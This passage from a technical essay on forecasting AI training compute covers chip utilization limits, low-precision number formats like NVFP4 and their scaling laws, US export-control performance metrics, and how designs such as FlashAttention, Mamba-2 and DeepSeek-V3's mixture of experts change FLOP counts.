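| Fast in-server links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links and shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and shorter delays | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Assumptions about training matter even more than the hardware. A larger batch gives the chips more to do at once, but only up to a point, because it serves to make the gradient more accurate. In a formula by McCandlish and colleagues (2018), from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, the progress made in one step is proportional to

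1 / (1 + c/b)

where b is the batch size and c is a constant called the critical batch size. At b = c, a step makes half as much progress as a step with an infinite batch. At b = 10c it makes 91%, so ten times the FLOP buys only 1.8 times the progress. MFU doesn't show this loss. The chips can be fully busy with operations that barely improve the model.

The critical batch size grows as models improve, but researchers disagree on how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate assumes that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a millionfold increase in compute allows a tenfold larger batch. Researchers at DeepSeek found something closer to the cube root, so the same increase would allow a batch almost 100 times as large. With that relation, the limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Changing one exponent moves the estimate by five orders of magnitude, so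 it is weak evidence for any particular limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the higher figure rather optimistic.

They also assume that chips never fail, that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens, and that the network only multiplies matrices, all of which make the limits too high. The three-month deadline, by contrast, lowers the limits. In their simplified formulas, the limits grow with the square of the training time, so a year-long run could be 16 times as large.

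Developers may soon be able to power runs of this size. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Utilization may therefore become a problem at about the size of Cotra's human-lifetime anchor, though developers can pay for faster links between servers. Her short-horizon anchor of 10³² FLOP is beyond the latency wall for a three-month run on H100s. But that figure assumes 2020 algorithms, and the run would fall below the wall if better algorithms reduced the figure a thousandfold.

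Forecasts that assume constant utilization therefore underestimate the cost of the largest runs, and the error grows with the size of the run. Money may still limit training runs before bandwidth does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, such as solving a math problem or writing software. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Much of the run therefore consists of generating text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's peak speed unused. Together AI, a company that rents out AI chips, says in *Research POV* (2025) that running models often uses less than 10% of that speed.

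Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. Suppose generation runs at 5% of peak speed and training at 40%. For each token and parameter, generation then takes as long as the chips would need for 2/0.05 = 40 FLOP at peak speed, and training takes as long as they would need for 6/0.4 = 15. The chips perform 8 FLOP in the time they could have performed 55, so overall utilization is about 15%. Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP but almost three-quarters of the time. If generation runs at 3% of peak speed instead, overall utilization drops to 10%, a quarter of the 40% for training alone.

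Timings from practice are consistent with this. According to the documentation of OpenRLHF, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, generation takes about 80% of running time. If training took the other 20% and ran at 40% of peak speed, generation ran at about 3%. This figure is inferred from the time share rather than measured directly, and the true value depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the attempts.

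Developers can use very large batches in reinforcement learning because, unlike when serving customers, nobody is waiting for the answers. But long attempts need large key-value caches, which limit how much a larger batch helps. Attempts also differ in length. Suppose a chip generates 50 tokens per second for each attempt, and most attempts are 5,000 tokens long but a few reach 50,000. Most finish in under two minutes, while the longest take about 17 minutes. If training can't begin until every attempt is complete, the chips spend most of that time on those few long attempts.

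Waiting also limits how often the model can learn. At 17 minutes per step, only about 7,800 steps fit into three months. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* makes the same point about older hardware, where slow generation leads to larger batches and fewer training steps. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on finished attempts while the chips generate new ones. Like oversized batches, this raises utilization but lowers the value of each FLOP, because the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model and the model may learn less from each one.

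For forecasters, reinforcement learning's share of total FLOP matters more than its exact utilization. If half the FLOP in a run go to pretraining at 40% utilization and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, overall utilization is 16%. A forecaster who assumed 40% throughout would underestimate the run's cost by a factor of 2.5. An outsider who used the same assumption to estimate FLOP from chip-hours would overestimate them by the same factor. Both errors will grow if reinforcement learning's share keeps growing.

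### Is unused speed a reserve or a limit?

In December 2025, two researchers drew opposite conclusions from low utilization. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, who is known for methods of running models with fewer bits per number, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) that hardware progress is nearly over. He takes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do everything people can, including physical work. Dan Fu of the University of California San Diego and Together AI, who worked on FlashAttention, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

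Dettmers argues that moving data limits a chip's useful speed. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel across the chip, and larger memories are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. He says engineers could easily build a chip with 10 exaFLOP/s (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) but could not supply it with data, so the extra FLOP/s would be useless. In his view, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and the gains since then came from features that designers can add only once, such as special units for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

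Dettmers combines this with the claim that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. Exponential improvements in GPUs used to supply that growth. Without them, developers have to pay for it themselves, and he predicted that scaling would become physically infeasible in one or two years.

Fu argues that developers underuse today's hardware. According to Together AI's summary of his essay, recent runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve an MFU of only about 20%. He expects large gains from designing software and hardware together and from training with 4-bit numbers. He also calls current models a lagging indicator, since developers trained them on older chips and the effects of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips are not yet visible. The two took the same positions a month later on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

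Fu's 20% matches the 8-bit column of the table above. Against the 16-bit peak, the same runs reach 35% to 39%, which leaves much less room for improvement. Even from 20%, better utilization could raise useful speed at most fivefold, and reaching 40% would double it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, the doubling equals about six months of growth and the fivefold gain about a year. The newer clusters Fu mentions would add to this, but they increase how much hardware developers have, not how well they use it.

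Fu's argument is stronger for pretraining than for generating text. In pretraining, the lost speed comes largely from communication, idle stages and failures, which engineers have reduced before. But when a model generates text with long caches, memory bandwidth alone can limit an H100 to a few per cent of its peak speed. Some of the unused speed in generation is therefore not a reserve, which supports Dettmers's view that faster arithmetic alone would be useless there.

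Dettmers's claim that GPUs have stopped improving is harder to defend, because he says chips lack memory bandwidth and Rubin has far more of it than the H100. But NVIDIA's figures are per chip and his claim is about performance per dollar, so the rising price of high-bandwidth memory supports it.

Dettmers and Fu also disagree about 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers considers it the last one-off gain, because going below four bits would only trade memory for speed, while Fu thinks developers have barely begun to use this gain in training. If Fu is right, training could get faster while reported MFU falls, because MFU divides by the chip's peak speed, which is much higher at 4 bits.

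## Whether 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit operations are the same unit

A 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit multiplication each count as one FLOP, although the 4-bit one uses fewer resources and is less precise. *Transformative AI and Compute* warns that a FLOP figure gives limited information without the number format. To convert between formats, a forecaster has to know how much the lower-precision operation saves and how much worse it makes the model. Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much developers can still gain from 4-bit numbers.

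### How a floating-point number uses its bits

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The number 6, for example, is 1.5 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its mantissa stores the 0.5 after the 1. A format's exponent bits determine the range of sizes it can cover, and its mantissa bits determine how many steps it has between one power of two and the next.

Two common 16-bit formats divide their bits differently. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, which gives it 1,024 steps per power of two but no numbers above 65,504. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, so it reaches about 3 × 10³⁸ but has only 128 steps per power of two. Language model developers mostly prefer BF16 because a number that is too large for the format can ruin a training run. The 4-bit format on NVIDIA's chips has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can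 represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

Shorter numbers need smaller circuits because a chip multiplies mantissas much as people do long multiplication, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Counting the leading 1, which the formats don't store, a BF16 multiplication combines 64 pairs of digits (8 × 8), while a 4-bit multiplication combines only 4 (2 × 2). The chip still adds up the products at higher precision, which is one reason speed rises by less than these figures suggest. Shorter numbers also use less memory and bandwidth.

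NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the speed of Blackwell chips in each format relative to 16-bit. The absolute speeds in the table are approximate and are based on a comparison of Rubin with Blackwell in Tom's Hardware, which implies about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Blackwell. The last column shows what the headline figure would be if NVIDIA doubled it for sparsity, as it does for the H100.

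| Format on Blackwell (GB200) | Speed relative to 16-bit | Trillion operations per second | Doubled for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 8-bit | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 6-bit | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The same chip could therefore have a headline speed from 2,500 to 20,000 trillion FLOP/s. The same figure can also describe two quite different speeds. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP/s both in 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity and in 8-bit arithmetic without it.

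On Blackwell, 6-bit operations are no faster than 8-bit ones, so speed doesn't depend only on the number of bits. The ratio between 4-bit and 16-bit speed also varies between chips. On the GB300, a later version of Blackwell, 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit. On Rubin, it is almost nine times as fast for training. These ratios depend on how much of each chip NVIDIA chooses to devote to each format.

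### How groups of numbers share a scale

A 4-bit format has only eight sizes available, so it would round most of a model's numbers to zero. Block scaling avoids this by giving each small group of numbers a shared multiplier. Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.012. The chip stores a multiplier of 0.002 and divides the group by it, so 0.012 becomes 6 and 0.003 becomes 1.5. But if the group contains an outlier of 0.12, the multiplier has to be 0.02. The 0.003 then becomes 0.15, which rounds to zero.

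Smaller groups limit the damage from outliers. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses groups of 32 numbers, while NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses groups of 16. MXFP4 also requires each multiplier to be a power of two. If the largest number in a group is slightly above 3, the ideal multiplier is slightly above 0.5, but MXFP4 rounds it up to 1, which leaves the values 4 and 6 unused in that group. NVFP4 stores its multipliers as 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can be closer to the ideal, and adds one 32-bit multiplier for the whole matrix.

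NVFP4 stores an 8-bit multiplier for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit to each, so a "4-bit" number takes 4.5 bits, compared with 4.25 in MXFP4.

### What a model loses at lower precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model trained at high precision:

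effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant that measures sensitivity to rounding. The formula has a cube because rounding affects the weights, the activations, and attention's stored keys and values, each of which contributes a factor. The fitted constants, which differ among the three, imply that a model keeps about 99% of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 83% at 8 bits and 19% at 4 bits.

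To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues assume that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits:

training cost = (6/16) × N × D × P

where D is the number of training tokens. At 16 bits this is the usual 6ND. At 8 bits, a developer with the same budget can double the product of parameters and tokens. Since 83% of the parameters remain effective, the budget buys about 1.7 times as much effective training as at 16 bits. At 4 bits it could pay for four times as much training, but only 19% of the parameters count, so the developer ends up with about 0.8 times as much. The optimum is 7 to 8 bits, and it is the same for any budget as long as the developer is free to choose the model's size. If the size is fixed, the best precision rises slowly as the budget grows.

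Kumar and colleagues concluded that developers might have to stop lowering precision before it falls below 4 bits, because going lower would require models more than four times as large. Their evidence is limited because they tested models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, simulated low precision on ordinary chips, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. They fitted the formula to integer formats, which space their values evenly, although floating-point tests showed a similar optimum. They also warn that the fitted constants depend heavily on the model and data.

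A better training method can change the answer. With the method in *QuEST* (2025), 4-bit training consistently outperformed every higher precision and slightly outperformed 3-bit. The 19% therefore reflects the training methods that Kumar and colleagues used as well as the number format. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier formula fits low-precision floating-point training poorly. Exponent bits, mantissa bits and the size of the scaling groups each affected its results separately, so even two 4-bit formats can need different conversion factors.

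Developers can also train a model at 16 bits and round its weights afterwards to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding harms a model more when it was trained on more tokens per parameter, perhaps because the extra training stores more information in each weight. Beyond some point, extra training makes the rounded model worse. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unrealistically large amount of training data, but for heavily trained models the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits. The training FLOP needed for a given ability therefore depend partly on the precision at which people will use the model.

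### Training a large model in four bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports a much larger test of 4-bit training. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in 8-bit. For most of the run, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, when training made smaller and smaller changes to the weights.

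Scores on standard tests were much closer. On MMLU-Pro, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On programming tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a gap the researchers suspect is partly noise. The 4-bit model did better on several other tests, including school mathematics.

Parts of the run used more than 4 bits, however. Training failed when every linear layer (a layer that consists of matrix multiplication) used 4-bit arithmetic, so the researchers kept 16% of these layers at 16 bits. They also kept attention and several smaller operations at 16 bits. They stored the master copy of the weights at 32 bits, because many updates are too small to change a 4-bit number.

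They also needed ways to control rounding errors. One replaces each group of 16 numbers with sums and differences of those numbers, which spreads any outliers across the group. The change cancels out when the chip multiplies the matrices. Another rounds gradients at random. For example, 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out instead of pushing the weights in one direction. Removing any of the main techniques made the 12-billion-parameter model train worse.

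The experiment shows that 4-bit pretraining can work at a useful scale, but the practical gain remains uncertain. The researchers concentrated on accuracy and did not report how much faster the training ran. NVIDIA also sells the chips and designed the format. The model is small by current standards, and some rounding problems appeared only in larger models and longer runs. Work on these problems continues in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which applies an extra correction to about 9% of a model's channels (the columns of numbers that pass between layers) in runs of 60 billion tokens.

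### One training run counted three ways

NVIDIA's researchers also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, once at 16 bits and once with NVFP4 in about 85% of the linear layers. By the 6ND rule, both runs took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

Weighting each operation by the number of bits it uses gives a different total. If the linear layers account for nearly all the arithmetic, 85% of the operations use 4 bits and 15% use 16, for an average of 5.8 bits. That is 36% of 16 bits, so the NVFP4 run counts as 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

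To judge how capable the model is, a forecaster could instead estimate how much 16-bit training would have reached the same loss. Compared with the 16-bit model, the NVFP4 model's loss was about 1.5% higher and an MXFP4 version's was about 2.5% higher. The MXFP4 version needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model, so one percentage point of loss was equivalent to about 36% more training. At that rate, 1.5 points are equivalent to about 60% more, and the 16-bit model could have matched the NVFP4 model with 63% of the tokens, or 3.0 × 10²² FLOP. This conversion is rough because it extrapolates from a single measurement.

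| Way of counting | 16-bit run | NVFP4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | 4.8 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²² |
| FLOP weighted by bits | 4.8 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 16-bit FLOP needed for the same loss | 4.8 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10²² |

Counting raw FLOP overstates what the NVFP4 run achieved by a factor of 1.6, and weighting FLOP by bits understates it by a factor of about 1.7. Under the formula by Kumar and colleagues, a fully 4-bit run would count as 19% of a 16-bit one, but this mostly 4-bit run was equivalent to 63%. The conversion factor changed about threefold with the format and the training method.

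The saving in chip time is smaller than you would expect from the chips' 4-bit speeds. The next table compares the two runs' chip time, assuming every operation runs at peak speed, and then adjusts for the higher loss.

| Chip | 4-bit speed relative to 16-bit | Time relative to 16-bit run | Gain for equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4 | 36% | 1.7-fold |
| GB300 | 6 | 29% | 2.2-fold |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 25% | 2.6-fold |

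The 15% of operations done at 16 bits take up a larger share of the time as 4-bit arithmetic gets faster. Even if 4-bit operations took no time, the gain would be only about 4.2-fold. The 12-billion-parameter model still trained stably with fewer layers at 16 bits, so developers may be able to do less than 15% of operations at 16 bits. If they halved that share without any further loss, the gain on Rubin would rise to about 3.5-fold.

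### Export rules and H100-equivalents

US export controls have an official way of weighting operations by their length. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers usually count each step as two operations. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, some authors count it as one FLOP, so their figures for the same chip are half as large.

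The main threshold for controlling a data-centre chip is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 600 trillion 8-bit ones or 1,200 trillion 4-bit ones. Because TPP weights each operation by its number of bits, a manufacturer can't make a chip look more or less powerful by quoting a different format, as long as halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. It does on the GB200, which scores about 40,000 in all three formats, but not on Rubin, which scores 64,000 in 16-bit arithmetic and 140,000 in 4-bit.

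In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added memory bandwidth to its policy on chip exports to China and Macau. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet other conditions, such as keeping the combined TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau to at most half that of the same product shipped to US customers. The rule does not change the definition of TPP.

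The Bureau gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200, which has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X comes close to both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The H200 and H100 perform arithmetic at the same speed, so they have the same TPP even though the H200 has 1.4 times the bandwidth.

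Epoch AI and other analysts often add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. These are easier to picture than a long FLOP/s figure, but the analyst still has to choose which measure of performance to compare. A Rubin chip counts as 4 H100s by 16-bit speed, 6.6 by memory bandwidth, and about 18 by the fastest training format on each chip. An estimate of the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents could therefore grow several times as fast under one convention as under another, even when both count the same chips.

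### How much growth came from shorter numbers

Switching to a shorter number format raises a chip's FLOP per dollar by the same factor whatever the chip costs. Trends in speed can therefore show how much shorter formats contributed to price-performance, even without good price data.

Gholami and colleagues report that peak speed rose about 60,000-fold over 20 years, and they credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a factor of ten. That is roughly a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold in the ten years that Ma and Patterson studied, while the average pace in the longer series would have given 243-fold. If shorter formats explain the whole difference, they also account for about a fifth of the growth by this measure. This is only a rough check, because the two series cover different machines and years.

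Shorter numbers have recently mattered more. From the H100 to Rubin, speed in the fastest training format rose about 18-fold, as that format went from 8-bit to 4-bit. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose only fourfold. The remaining factor of 4.4, slightly more than half of the growth, came from shorter numbers. A forecaster who extends the 18-fold trend and compares it with a requirement based on 16-bit training will predict too early a date for the system to become affordable. Using 16-bit speeds throughout would give too late a date, because 4-bit training does save some money.

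Most of the growth available from shorter number formats has now been used up. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, going from four bits to one would make arithmetic at most four times as fast, a small part of the millionfold fall in price that Cotra assumes. Block scaling also takes up a larger share of memory as numbers get shorter. With an 8-bit multiplier for every 16 numbers, a 1-bit number takes 1.5 bits and an NVFP4 number takes 4.5, so the memory saving is threefold instead of fourfold.

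Models can train at these precisions, but doing so may not be worthwhile. *QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations, but its best results came at about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies models whose weights have very few bits. Its formula, like that of Kumar and colleagues, treats lower precision as reducing the effective parameter count. Using fewer bits for only the weights speeds up text generation but not the arithmetic in training, because current chips need both numbers in a multiplication to have the same precision.

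Even the step from 8 bits to 4 may bring little. Given the mix of formats in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit run would take about 30% less time than the 8-bit run on a GB200 at peak speed. If making up 1.5 points of loss again took about 60% more training, the 4-bit run would need slightly more chip time than the 8-bit run to reach the same loss. Using 16-bit arithmetic near the end of training closes most of the gap in loss and should leave a modest gain. The two models had almost equal test scores even without that change, so a developer who cares about those scores would keep nearly all of the time saved. Most developers have yet to get this gain, as Fu says, but the evidence so far supports Dettmers's view that it is the last large gain from shorter numbers.

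## How architectures designed for particular chips change the FLOP count

Developers can also save computation by changing the model or how they calculate it. Cotra and Davidson both treat such improvements as a single multiplier. Forecasting is harder if the multiplier varies with the chip or the size of the training run, and developers design many architectures for the chips they have.

### Parameters, FLOP and speed

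*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) found that the same models can rank differently by parameters, FLOP and speed. The Universal Transformer uses the same parameters in every layer. It does well for its number of parameters, but running a layer again takes as much arithmetic as running a new one, so it looks less efficient per FLOP. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, does badly per parameter but well per FLOP and per second.

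A lower FLOP count also doesn't always make a model faster. EfficientNets are image classifiers that researchers found by searching automatically for designs with few FLOP. Such a search does not penalize operations that run slowly. EfficientNets were among the most accurate models for their FLOP count, but on an NVIDIA V100, Swin Transformers were more accurate for the time they took.

Dehghani and colleagues also enlarged an image transformer in two ways, making one version with 48 layers and another with wider layers. The two had similar FLOP and parameter counts, but the 48-layer version was clearly more accurate for its FLOP count. Its advantage was no longer clear when they compared speed, because a chip has to compute layers one after another but can work on many parts of a wide layer at once.

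Small details of a chip also affect how much memory a model uses. Google's TPU v3 rounds the length of an input up to a multiple of 128. An image cut into 256 pieces fits exactly, but many image transformers add one more token to represent the whole image. The 257 tokens then take up as much memory as 384 would.

### FlashAttention

In attention, a model calculates a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax step then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to average information from the other tokens. Standard programs write the whole table of scores to the chip's main memory, then read it back for the next step. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the table has about a million entries, while each matrix used to compute it may have only 65,000.

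*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the table of attention scores by splitting the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's fast local memory. This is difficult because softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running sum and corrects it with each new block. Suppose the first block of a row contains the scores 1 and 2. Programs subtract the largest score to keep the numbers small, so the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰, or about 1.37. If the next block contains a 4, the largest score has risen by 2, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻² before adding the new terms. The final answer is the same as if it had processed the whole row at once.

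The backward pass needs the table again, so FlashAttention recalculates it block by block. In a test with the attention settings of GPT-2 medium on an A100, this raised the number of operations by 13%. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, so the average operation took less than a sixth as long.

Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations, but many of their methods saved no time because they ignored memory traffic. On texts of up to 512 tokens, FlashAttention was faster than all the approximations that Dao and colleagues tested. Some approximations overtook it beyond about 1,000 tokens, where the saving in operations was large enough to matter.

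The benefit also depends on the chip. FlashAttention's memory traffic is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the chip's local memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the gains are modest on older hardware and that A100s can't use the 8-bit arithmetic that speeds up FlashAttention-3.

Whole models sped up less than attention alone. BERT-large trained 15% faster than the previous speed record, and GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with two widely used programs. For a forecaster, the speedup improves utilization and leaves the FLOP requirement almost unchanged. But FlashAttention also made longer inputs practical. It produced the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens, which nobody could have predicted from a FLOP count.

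### When exponentials are the bottleneck

Four years later, the same calculation had a different bottleneck. Each processor core in NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as a core in the H100, but still calculates only 16 exponentials.

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on a block of 128 by 128 scores. The 8.4 million FLOP of matrix multiplication take 1,024 cycles, and so do the 16,384 exponentials. On an H100, the matrix multiplications would take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials 1,024. If NVIDIA doubled the matrix speed again and changed nothing else, this block would run no faster, because the exponentials would still take 1,024 cycles.

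Bartoldson and colleagues describe the usual FLOP count as including functions such as exponentials along with additions and multiplications. By this count, exponentials are 0.2% of the operations in the block, but one exponential takes as much of a B200 core's time as 512 matrix operations, compared with 256 on an H100.

FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials on the chip's general-purpose units, which would otherwise be underused. To find 2^3.4, for example, it splits the power into 2³ × 2^0.4. Multiplying by 2³ only changes the exponent of a floating-point number, and a short polynomial approximates 2^0.4 well. This replaces one exponential with several additions and multiplications, but it saves time because the general-purpose units work at the same time as the units that normally compute exponentials. FlashAttention-4 also skips the correction to the running sum when the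 largest score has barely changed.

The program reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's 16-bit peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, but newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and run at a similar speed, according to the web version of *FlashAttention-4*. *FLAMIA* (2026), which describes a later attention program, gives the B300's rate as 32 exponentials per cycle, twice the B200's. The slowness of exponentials was therefore partly specific to one generation of chips.

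### Rewriting a recurrent model as matrix multiplication

FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, but designers sometimes change what a model calculates to suit the chip. State-space models are an example. Instead of comparing every pair of tokens, they keep a summary of the text, called a state, and update it after each token. In the simplest case,

new state = a × old state + input

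where a controls how much the model remembers. The state stays the same size however long the text is, so the work grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. But the model Mamba, which uses this approach, ran less efficiently than a transformer on AI chips because its updates didn't use their matrix units.

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, found another way to do the calculation. After three tokens, the state is

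x₃ + a₃x₂ + a₃a₂x₁

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the inputs. Every state is a weighted sum of inputs, so a program can put all the weights in one matrix and multiply. For a long text that matrix would be enormous. Their new model, Mamba-2, therefore cuts the text into blocks, uses matrix multiplication within each block and passes only the state from one block to the next. *When control meets large language models* (2026) also credits this division into blocks for Mamba-2's faster training.

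The block method can take more operations than updating the state one token at a time. By a rough count, with a state of 64 by 64 numbers and blocks of 64 tokens, it takes about 33,000 FLOP per token instead of 20,000. Even so, Dao and Gu report that their program ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's.

To gain this speed, Mamba-2 uses a single number to set how fast the whole state fades, whereas in Mamba each part can fade at its own rate. Dao and Gu say this change makes the layer slightly less expressive. They also rearranged the model so that chips sharing a layer have to synchronise half as often.

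Models with the new design still performed well. With 2.7 billion parameters, Mamba-2 outperformed Pythia-6.9B, a transformer trained on the same dataset. For the same number of tokens, Mamba-2 needs 39% of Pythia's training FLOP by the 6ND rule. Pythia is not the strongest transformer of its size, but Mamba-2 also beat an improved transformer design on loss and training time. These tests covered only small and medium-sized models. The speed advantage also depends on text length. Mamba-2's layer is about as fast as FlashAttention-2 at 2,000 tokens and six times as fast at 16,000.

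### Mixture of experts and DeepSeek-V3

Mixture-of-experts models save FLOP but need more memory and communication. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, so training it takes about an eighteenth of the FLOP of a dense model of the same size. The chips still have to store every parameter. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill more than eight H100s, while a dense model with 37 billion parameters fits on one.

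Dehghani and colleagues point out that the FLOP savings don't produce equally large gains in speed. Choosing the experts takes time, and experts on different chips have to exchange data, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model is 8,192 numbers wide and sends each token to eight experts, all on different servers. At 16 bits per number, each layer sends 262 kilobytes per token, including the experts' replies. With 60 layers and a backward pass, that comes to 31 megabytes, which takes 0.63 milliseconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second. If the model has 37 billion active parameters and its chips sustain 400 trillion FLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 0.56 milliseconds.

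DeepSeek, a Chinese company, faced this problem when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export rules. The H800's links to other chips in its server are less than half as fast as the H100's, but still about three times as fast as the network between servers.

DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers, according to the DeepSeek-V3 technical report. Each server receives one copy of the token and passes it to the right chips over its internal links. In the example above, this would halve the traffic between servers and cut the network time to 0.31 milliseconds. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to manage communication. It also compressed the stored keys and values used in attention, which saves memory but adds some arithmetic.

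DeepSeek's utilization was still close to that of Llama 4 Behemoth, another mixture-of-experts model trained in 8-bit, if Meta used H100s. The slower links therefore seem to have reduced utilization only slightly, although the two models differ in other ways. With faster links, DeepSeek might have chosen another model with a different FLOP count, in which case the requirement would depend partly on US trade policy.

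### Gains that grow with scale

The designs so far mainly change how long a FLOP takes or how much data it needs. Forecasters also need to know how many FLOP a better algorithm saves at a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that saving is the same at every scale. It starts from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

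They first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, normalization, optimizers (the procedures that update the parameters) and other components. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them combined, including the switch from LSTMs (the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers), cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

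The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The advantage of transformers grew with scale. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as modern transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

If this trend continued, efficiency would have improved 3,360-fold by 2023 for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The change from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

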